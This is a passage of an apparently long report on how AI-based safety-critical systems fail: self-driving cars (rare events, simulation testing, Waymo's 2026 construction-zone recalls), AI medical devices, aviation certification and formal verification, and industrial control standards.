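Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think the difficulty is that dangerous events are rare and driving involves a vast number of variables, so most of the data contain very little information about the events that matter. They call this the curse of rarity, and it affects both training and testing. They don't consider the shape of the distribution's tail essential to the problem.

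During training, the program computes a small change to every weight from each example, then applies the average change over a batch. Suppose one example in a million shows a car close to a crash, and only such examples teach the network anything about avoiding one. The changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average, but never exactly in a single batch. The remainder is noise, which can be large enough to hide the useful change from a near-crash example.

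Liu and Feng prove how bad this gets. If *p* is the share of examples that are critical, then

variance using all examples ≥ (1/*p*) × variance using only the critical ones,

where the variance measures how much the estimated change to a weight fluctuates from batch to batch. With *p* at one in a million, a batch would have to be at least a million times larger to give an equally steady estimate. The proof assumes that the ordinary examples cancel out exactly on average, and that a typical suggestion is about as large in ordinary examples as in critical ones. Real training will meet neither condition perfectly, though Liu and Feng argue that the conclusion survives if the first holds approximately.

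Researchers note that existing methods for unbalanced data can handle roughly 1,000 ordinary examples for each rare one, but driving data often contain more than a million ordinary examples for each safety-critical one. The problem gets worse as a car becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events for developers to learn from.

One possible remedy is to train only on critical examples, but someone has to decide which ones are critical. Liu and Feng pointed out in a 2022 draft that the network needs both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even in a crash recording, much of the data may be uninformative until someone makes a dangerous move.

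Besides more data on rare events, Liu and Feng suggest two other approaches. One is to build networks that generalize better, as people do when they learn to drive in less than 100 hours. That figure somewhat understates the experience required, because learner drivers have already spent years seeing how people and objects move. Liu and Feng place some hope in vision-language models, but the ones that Xie and colleagues tested often gave plausible answers about a road without an image of it. The other approach is to reduce the number of dangerous situations, by driving defensively or by giving the car information from roadside sensors. For example, a car that slows down beside every row of parked vans doesn't need to recognize everything that might come out from behind them.

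### Searching for failures in the network

Researchers first looked for rare failures inside the network. DeepXplore, which Pei, Cao and colleagues presented in 2017, borrowed an idea from ordinary software testing, where engineers check that their tests run every line of code. A network's code is the same few operations for every image, so DeepXplore counted units instead:

neuron coverage = units that at least one test image activates above a threshold ÷ all units.

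Coverage is the share of a network's units that a set of test images activates. If 100 images together activate 340 of a network's 1,000 units, coverage is 34%. DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same task and altered an image step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate inactive units. Disagreement revealed likely errors even when the right answer wasn't known, because if one network steers left and two steer right, at least one is probably wrong. In a well-known example, darkening a picture of a bend made one network steer towards the guard rail.

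DeepTest (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied changes such as rain, fog, blur and slight rotation to road images, and kept combinations that raised coverage. It needed only one network, because adding rain to an image should barely change the steering angle. The two tools and their successors found thousands of images that caused errors.

Those errors were real, but coverage was a poor guide to them. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared test images generated with and without a push for higher coverage. The higher-coverage images tended to reveal fewer defects and looked less natural. The analogy with code coverage is weak. A line of code that never runs is certainly untested, but a single unit doesn't correspond to a piece of behaviour in the same way. A set of ordinary daytime pictures might activate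 nearly every unit without including one pedestrian at night.

### Searching for dangerous traffic

Later work mostly searches for dangerous situations on a simulated road. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines a measure of safety *f*(*X*) for traffic conditions *X*, such as the shortest time to a collision during a drive, and estimates the probability that the measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic. It doesn't try to prove a car correct, because no simple definition of correct driving covers every exception. For example, a car may do well to run a red light if an out-of-control truck is coming up from behind. Norden and colleagues used this approach to test openpilot. Like fuzzing for code defects, the search produces a list of failures, but it also produces a probability.

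In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the lesson about critical examples to the traffic around the car by training a network to control the other vehicles. These vehicles usually drive like people in recordings of real traffic, but occasionally one makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The network learned when such a move would be most informative. To overcome the curse of rarity, the researchers removed the moments when no crash was near from the training data. In one experiment, these were 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all the data made no progress.

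A test full of aggressive drivers overstates the crash rate, so each crash has to count for less. If a certain cut-in happens once in 10,000 opportunities on real roads and once in ten in the test, a crash that follows from it counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. Over a whole drive *x*, the weight is

*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *P* is the drive's probability in natural traffic and *q* its probability in the test. In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres at a time along a two-lane motorway. It crashed in one drive in 6.3 million in natural traffic, and in one in 310 in the hostile version. After weighting, the two versions gave the same crash rate. Estimating it to within 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic but only 91,000 in the hostile version, which is about 2,100 times fewer. On a model of a busy German roundabout, the saving was about 2,400-fold.

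These large savings make it practical to test a new software version before release. But the natural traffic was itself simulated from recorded driving, and the weighting guarantees only that the fast test gives the same result on average as the slow one. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, both tests will be wrong by the same amount, however many drives they include. The method also varies only what the other vehicles do, so it won't reveal failures caused by a mattress in the road, a flood or an officer directing traffic.

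### Recorded and generated scenes

Other researchers collect unusual scenes from real driving. The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which Xu, Lin and colleagues published in 2025, contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. People rated several possible paths for the car in each scene, since there is often more than one good response, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. Like other tests on recordings, this can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the model's path. Some situations under the 0.03% threshold also occur many times a day across a large fleet.

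Generated scenes can cover even rarer events. In February 2026, Waymo described a world model, a network that generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect in a scene that never happened. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant. Developers can generate as many examples of a rare event as they like, but someone has to think of the event first. An automatic search over generated scenes might find events nobody thought of, but it could also find scenes that are impossible.

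### From the simulator to the road

Tang and colleagues treat the gap between simulated and real testing as one of the field's main open problems. A simulator may produce failures that would never occur on a road, which wastes engineers' time, or, worse, it may miss failures that would occur there.

The most direct check is to run the same scenario in simulation and on a test track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a real car and a dummy pedestrian. A little over 60% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and over 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests. But the experiment was small, and a few missed failures in every hundred tests would be far too many for a car that has to go millions of miles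 between crashes.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln running Autoware, on a motorway track and an urban one. The surrounding traffic was simulated, which kept the tests safe. They could therefore check how the car steered and braked in response to virtual vehicles, but not whether its cameras would have detected real ones.

Whether a failure in simulation would also happen on real roads probably depends on its cause. A planner that ignores uncertainty will do so on any road, but a network that fails to recognize a generated elephant may be reacting to a flaw in the image, and testing it on real images is the only way to find out. Simulated crash rates transfer least well to real driving, because they depend on how often each situation occurs as well as on what the car does in it.

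### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo's June 2026 recall shows how hard it can be to decide whether a failure is an edge case. In *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, Jacobs introduces the recall by saying that the challenge has always been edge cases, such as temporary roadwork, rather than ordinary driving.

Waymo described 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger in one May incident said that the car sped up among the signs and lights, and that police chased it.

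A fleet encounters construction zones often. The recall covered 3,871 cars, and if each encountered a closed freeway lane only once a year, the fleet would encounter more than ten a day. The zones in Phoenix were also foreseeable, since they were planned in advance and had signs. After April at the latest, construction zones were a known hazard.

In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo said that the cars had put too high a priority on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognized the zone, or both. The wrong priority is a logical error. For example, a car might steer between the cones to avoid something in its own lane because its rules rank that danger above entering a closed lane. Not recognizing the zone is a performance insufficiency. The filing does not specify how many of the 13 incidents had each cause.

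Some of these failures may still be edge cases. Perhaps the cars handled nearly all closures well and failed only where the cones were unusually spaced or another hazard appeared at the wrong moment. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. If they met ten a day between 11 April and 18 May, they failed at about 3% of them, which is not rare, but if they met 1,000 a day, they failed at only about 0.03%. Five of the incidents happened on one day and seven on another, which suggests that a few confusing layouts each caused several cars with similar software to fail.

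The remedy addressed both causes. New software improved how the cars recognize construction zones, gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more scope to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive without a human driver had the update.

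Even so, 11 more cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes, which it attributed to "unusual circumstances". It was still working on the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

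Based on Koopman's argument, the June update may have fixed the layouts Waymo had seen, and the autumn brought new ones. In that case each repair works, but a great many are needed. Alternatively, the update may never have fixed the general problem, in which case the design needs to change. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing how the 11 closures differed from the first 13. More freeway driving could also have produced more incidents even if the cars had become better at avoiding them.

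The other recall Waymo filed that day is closer to a true edge case. One of its cars was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals. Officers directing traffic are fairly uncommon, and an obstruction at that moment is rarer still, though both are ordinary events. From this one case, an engineer could have inferred the general rule that an instruction to stop still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

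### Restricting where the car drives

When its cars can't yet handle a situation, a company can keep them out of it by narrowing the operational design domain (the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive). Waymo restricted freeway driving after the incidents in April and again in May. This defence needs no new training data and takes effect at once. It can also protect against hazards that nobody has identified, since a car that stays off freeways avoids all freeway hazards.

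Restricting the operating domain works best when the boundary is easy to check. A car's map always shows whether a road is a freeway. "Freeways without closed lanes" is much harder to check because the system has to identify closures, which is the problem the restriction was meant to avoid. On 6 November 2026, Waymo changed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three of them drove through coned-off lanes, Infobae reports. If a list of planned closures were 95% complete and the fleet would otherwise meet ten closures a day, it would still meet an unlisted one every other day on average. The weather limits Waymo introduced after the flood in San Antonio had the same weakness when a storm arrived before the warning.

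On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips across the United States.

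A ban on freeways slows journeys and moves some trips onto city streets, where the cars are closer to pedestrians and cyclists. This added risk may offset some of the reduction in freeway risk. Cars that avoid construction zones also stop producing the data that would help fix the problem. To keep collecting such data, Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Commercial pressure leads companies to expand the domain again. On 21 November 2025, a year before the ban, the same department had approved a larger domain for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to another state regulator. Each new city or type of road can bring kinds of surprise that did not occur in earlier driving, and a clean record elsewhere gives no upper bound on how often they will occur.

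## The same failure classes in medicine, aviation and industrial control

Hospitals, aircraft and industrial plants also have hardware faults, bugs, logical errors, degraded sensing and edge cases, but in different proportions than self-driving cars do. Of the three sectors, medicine has the most field data and aviation has the most detailed guidance. Public evidence on industrial control consists mostly of research on testing methods.

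### Recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, most of which work with scans or other images. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a trial on patients. As with cars, a recall can mean either a correction, such as a software update, or removal.

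*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 listed devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, delayed or lost functions for 44, and physical or biochemical hazards for 27.

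These categories describe effects. A wrong measurement might come from a worn sensor, a bug or a network used on a kind of patient it wasn't trained on. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the root causes on record with the FDA for 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices with those for recalls of other devices.

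| Recorded root cause | All 510(k) devices | Software-related devices | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 7% | 32% | 42% |
| Device design | 14% | 15% | 8% |
| Substandard material or component | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Process control | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Still under investigation | 9% | 6% | 23% |

"Software design" can mean either that the code didn't follow the plan or that the plan was wrong, so the figures don't distinguish bugs from logical errors. But they suggest that AI-enabled devices fail in much the same ways as other software.

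*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributes 85 of the recalls to software. Few of its examples describe a trained model that makes poor predictions. The clearest is a device whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment. Among the other examples, one product could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and another could flip images. Lubricating grease on two devices left dots or lines on head scans, which is degraded sensing. A cracked probe handle fits none of the five failure classes because it has nothing to do with what the device computes.

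Many of the problems seem to come from the device around the model. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The most commonly recorded problem was usage, which affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Misuse is a human failure and falls outside the five classes, although a confusing screen that makes misuse more likely can be a logical error.

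However, recalls probably undercount poor predictions, because these are harder for a doctor to notice than a flipped image or a scanner that won't start. When the software misses a tumour, its output looks the same as it would for a healthy scan, and if the cancer turns up a year later, people may not connect it with the software.

### Injury reports and their limits

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 943 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. No report included the event's location, although a model's accuracy can depend on where people use it. Two reports were classified as deaths, but the callers had not linked either death to the device. The reporting form also has no suitable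 category for a model that works well in one population and badly in another.

Many reports concerned a system that identifies microbes by comparing test results with stored profiles. Many of its misidentifications seem to have come from gaps in those profiles, much as a street-scene network with no category for dogs has to label a dog as something else.

The Reuters special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in TruDi's first three years or so. After the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the agency received at least 100 such reports, and at least ten people were reportedly injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Acclarent, which sold the system,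 denies their allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

The rise from eight reports to 100 doesn't prove that the AI caused harm, because the number of operations may have grown too. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If that is true, the specification was at fault, because a product that met the goal would still be unsafe.

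Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed and to user confusion. A doctor who sees no alert can't tell which of these was the cause, just as an observer may not be able to tell from a car's behaviour whether perception or planning went wrong.

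### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Recalls and injury reports can miss a model that predicts poorly, so researchers test models on patients from hospitals that took no part in developing them. The best-known model tested this way is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its first version is a logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network but faces the same problem when used in a setting that differs from the one where it was developed.

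*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic Systems' sepsis model on 27,697 patients. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.63 means that if one patient with sepsis and one without are picked at random, the model gives the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

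Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. Both choices look more like logical errors than effects of using the model in a new hospital, because the model worked as designed.

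In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees and is adjusted to each hospital's past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

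False alarms are still common. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the study involved sepsis. An alert set to catch 60% of these would flag about 25 of them, along with about 163 of the other 959 visits, so only 13% of flagged visits would involve sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's setting. Adjusting the alert score locally therefore reduces the effect of moving a model between hospitals, but each hospital still has to measure the result.

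Deep networks have the same difficulty. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that, in a Johns Hopkins review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for reading medical images, over 80% did worse on external data, and 24% of all 86 did substantially worse. A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), includes a fracture detector trained on younger patients that raised many more false alarms when tested on older ones.

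### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators want much of this evidence before a system enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA added Level 3 and systems that learn by trial and error to its draft guidance.

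In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system is for, where it must not be used, and how the developers selected and labeled the data. It also suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or changed data. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic.

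In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also observes that deep-learning systems gain their abilities by learning instead of design, so the engineering principles that normally guide a design are absent. In conventional avionics, engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but they can't trace requirements to a network's weights.

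*CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, describes a substitute. Engineers verify the data and the training process, then the trained network, and then the network again after converting it to run in its final form. The last check can expose bugs in the conversion, such as a colour order that differs between the training program and the aircraft's software.

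Verification is easier if the network stays fixed after training. Zhang and Li (2020) explain in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that a network with fixed weights behaves deterministically, so engineers may be able to analyse it in advance. A network that keeps learning needs verification while it operates. If its weights changed during a flight, the regulator's evidence would describe an earlier version of the network.

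### Formal verification and ACAS Xu

A narrow task helps too, because engineers can sometimes prove how a small network will behave. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of encounters and stored it in tables that took up more than two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both. It then scores five options, from no turn to a weak or strong turn to either side.

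Even with five inputs, tests can cover only a sample of the possible encounters. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that can prove a statement about every input within a given range. It makes use of the fact that a ReLU unit has only two modes (zero or unchanged), and within each mode the calculation is linear and easy to check. Suppose a tiny network calculates a warning score from the distance *d* to another aircraft, between 0 and 2 kilometres:

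score = 3 − 2*d* + 2 × ReLU(*d* − 1).

Checking the ReLU's two modes is enough to prove that the score never falls below 1 at any distance. If *d* is at most 1, the ReLU gives zero and the score is 3 − 2*d*, which is at least 1. If *d* is greater than 1, the score is 3 − 2*d* + 2*d* − 2 = 1.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of modes. Reluplex rules out many of them together and examines separate cases only when it has to. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "no turn" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which one network broke a different rule, the kind of rare error that random tests can easily miss.

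These proofs leave several kinds of failure open. If the engineers wrote the wrong rule, the network can satisfy it and still be unsafe. The proofs also assume the five input numbers are correct, so a faulty sensor can lead to advice that fits those numbers but is wrong for the aircraft's real position. They treat the weights as exact, but a real computer rounds its calculations, and its bits may flip. Each proof covers a single piece of advice, while an encounter involves a series of them as both aircraft move.

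A further problem with a car's pedestrian detector is that a one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian. Engineers can try to prove that small changes to one image won't alter the output, but that proof wouldn't cover an image of a different pedestrian.

### Industrial control

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry and the one from which ISO 26262 derives, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, the third level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by testing would take 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine. The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers develop and check the software, and highly recommends formal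 methods for the upper levels. According to Zhang and Li, the edition in force when they wrote did not recommend AI for such software.

A review of 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on testing and verifying neural-network control software compares the methods with nine properties that IEC 61508 requires. Most of the research addressed correctness, completeness, fault tolerance and freedom from built-in faults, but little addressed repeatability. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that fail on different inputs.

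None of the 83 papers addressed defence against common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose each of two controllers fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each controller's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about once in 925 demands, more than ten times as often. Two networks trained on the same data may well share more than a tenth of their failures, like the pedestrian detectors trained only in sunshine.

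Newer guidance deals more directly with networks. The 2024 ISO and IEC technical report TR 5469 sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards are sufficient for them, sufficient with additional methods, or insufficient. A document on the website of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation discusses how far a nuclear plant can tolerate failures of its AI, as well as automated and human supervision.

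Tolerating a network's failures is often more practical in an industrial plant than on a road. If a tank might burst, a simple device can open a valve whenever the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the network does. A car has no single measurement that is enough to decide whether it should brake.

The simple device can also fail, and a poor controller makes it act more often. Suppose the valve fails to open once in 1,000 demands. If a conventional controller lets the pressure reach the limit once a year, the tank bursts about once in 1,000 years. If a neural controller handles an unusual mixture of chemicals badly and lets the pressure reach the limit ten times a year, the interval falls to 100 years. IEC 61508 also sets different targets for a safety function that has to act more than once a year, so the engineers would have to reassess the valve.

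### How the sectors differ

| | Medicine | Aviation | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Mostly ground level | A few hundred times more neutrons at cruising altitude | Mostly ground level, more near some nuclear equipment |
| Time to react | Seconds in surgery, often hours in diagnosis | Often seconds | Milliseconds to hours |
| Human check | Usually a clinician | Usually a pilot or controller | Operators, often with automatic shutdown |
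| Updates | Uneven between hospitals | Slow, because changes need approval | Slow, often during planned shutdowns |
| Incident reports | Many, with gaps | Detailed investigations | Few public reports on neural controllers |

Radiation makes hardware faults a greater concern in aviation than elsewhere. The 45 ACAS Xu networks together hold about 600,000 weights. At the ground-level rate of one flip every 7,000 hours for ten million weights, they would have one flip about every 117,000 hours. If the flip rate rose in proportion to the neutron count, which is 300 times higher in flight, the interval would fall to about 390 flight hours. Error-correcting memory would repair nearly all of these flips, and an aircraft needs it or an equivalent.

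A brief fault does little damage when there is plenty of time to act. The Epic sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a corrupted score would usually be replaced before it affected treatment, but a wrong assumption about sepsis would affect every score. A surgeon or a drone has no time to wait for a corrected value, so engineers must consider soft errors and brief sensor faults as well as lasting faults. They must also consider edge cases that leave nobody time to work out what is happening.

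People are good at catching conspicuous failures. A radiologist will probably spot an upside-down image, and an operator may notice an impossible pressure reading. They are more likely to miss plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong instrument position or a low risk score for a patient who is becoming ill. Clinicians, like drivers, may also stop responding after many false alarms. In medicine, gradual errors caused by changed surroundings are therefore more dangerous than the crashes and display faults that dominate recall descriptions.

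Slow updates leave known bugs and logical errors in service for longer, but they also give new ones fewer chances to enter. Waymo's school-bus repair reached its whole fleet within 12 days, but Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 medical recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first Epic model in August 2025, almost three years after its successor came out. In aviation, a repair may need fresh approval, so it is worth finding bugs and logical errors before release. In hospitals, patients, equipment and treatments keep changing while the model stays the same, so a model that was accurate when it arrived can become less accurate.

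Incident reporting determines which of these failures become known. Aviation investigators can reconstruct events from flight recorders, which helps them distinguish a sensor fault from a bad decision. When medical reports omit the location, investigators can't tell from them that a model fails mainly in one hospital, so published counts are likely to understate distribution shift and overstate the share of faults that are easy to see. Too little public information exists about neural controllers in industry to say which failure class causes the most harm. Common-cause failures deserve particular attention in industrial plants, because safety there depends heavily on a second safeguard working when the first one fails.

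## Which failure classes are treated as most pressing

People who work on self-driving cars disagree about which failures are most pressing, partly because "pressing" can mean frequent, severe, hard to detect, or shared by every car in a fleet. Priorities may also differ between fields. An engineer at a chemical plant may worry most about two safeguards failing together, and an aircraft designer about radiation.

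A formula keeps these meanings apart. Suppose that *N* cars have a certain fault, that it makes each of them fail *r* times a day, that each failure does harm *h*, and that engineers take *T* days to find and repair the fault. The expected harm before the repair is

*N* × *r* × *h* × *T*.

Frequent failures have a large *r*, and severe ones have a large *h*. Faults that are hard to detect have a large *T*, and those that a whole fleet shares have a large *N*.

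Imagine a fleet of 3,000 cars in which three have a defective chip and all have the same functional insufficiency. If each failure does equal harm, the comparison might look like this:

| | Defective chip | Functional insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | 3 | 3,000 |
| Failures per affected car | one in 1,000 days | one in 100,000 days |
| Failures in the whole fleet | one in 333 days | one in 33 days |
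| Time until repair | 1,000 days | 60 days |
| Expected failures before repair | 3 | 1.8 |

The chip is the greater danger to a passenger in one of the three cars. The insufficiency causes most of the fleet's failures each month, but the chip does more harm in total because it stays in service much longer. The figures are invented, and *T* partly depends on the other quantities, since a fault that makes some car fail every month is usually found sooner than one that causes a failure once a year.

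The hazard rating in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers only some of this. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Engineers grade severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction matters) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that a driver can hardly prevent the harm. In effect, the rating table adds the three numbers. A total of 7 gives level A, the lowest, and 10 gives level D, the strictest. Anything below 7 is labelled QM, for quality management, meaning ordinary quality control is enough. The rating doesn't account for how long a fault would stay hidden or how many cars share it.

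### Each field starts from its own failures

Most research on these failures studies one class and sets the others aside rather than ranking them. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* explains that work on hardware faults assumes genuine input data and a network designed and built as well as its developers could manage, which excludes attacks, bugs and logical errors. Researchers who study hardware faults worry that a corrupted number may raise no alarm, so they mostly judge how pressing a failure is by how hard it is to detect.

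Patel and colleagues reviewed work on functional insufficiencies rather than hardware faults. They searched for papers that mention ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, and narrowed 1,014 results to 51. Such a search can show what the field studies, but neither it nor a search for "soft error" can show which of the two kinds of failure matters more.

Software engineers who count repairs in public repositories find software bugs but not hardware faults like radiation-flipped bits, which leave nothing to repair in the code. Their strongest reason for concern is that every car with the same software version has the same bug. Security researchers assume an attacker will look for the worst case, so they care about how much damage one attack could do and how many cars it would work on.

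The work on ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to an argument about priority. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, object that companies often exclude parts rated QM from rigorous safety analysis. Their example is a Level 2 system that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel when perception software classifies the road as suitable. If the software is wrong, the driver may let go where the system can't steer reliably. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis gave it a severity of 2, meaning severe but probably survivable injuries, and a controllability of 2.

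With those two grades, the ISO 26262 total reaches 7 only if the exposure is at least 3, so the hazard gets no safety level in a rare situation. ISO 21448 calls for a further look at the remaining risk however rare the situation is. This difference matters for edge cases, which are rare by definition. Abbaspour and colleagues show that a hazard can slip between the standards, but they assume that the remaining risk in their example is unacceptable and don't show how much harm such hazards cause.

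Direct comparisons by practitioners are scarce. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, report on six workshops with Swedish companies, including Volvo, and a survey of 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems. Workshop participants kept returning to robustness, which they tended to describe as "something you can trust". They discussed a camera system that detects animals. Even at dusk, in rain or in sun glare, it should not miss an animal or brake for one that isn't there, since needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

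In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents rated robustness extremely important, and it stood out from the other six problems. Only adversarial attacks seemed less urgent than the rest, and the difference was minor. Priorities differed in the published research. Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found six challenges related to the enormous number of possible inputs, four related to robustness and one related to attacks.

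The survey supports ISO 21448's attention to poor sensing conditions. It doesn't show that practitioners worry less about hardware faults or coding errors, because neither was on the list. The answers also date from summer 2017, only 20 respondents worked mainly in the car industry, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning.

### What test drivers reported in California

Field records might show which failures are frequent. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements, when a test driver or the system ended automated driving. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted 14,778 of these reports from 2022 and 2023 by the part of the driving system where the trouble appeared.

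| Category | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Planning | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| System (hardware and software) | 11% | 24% | 17% |
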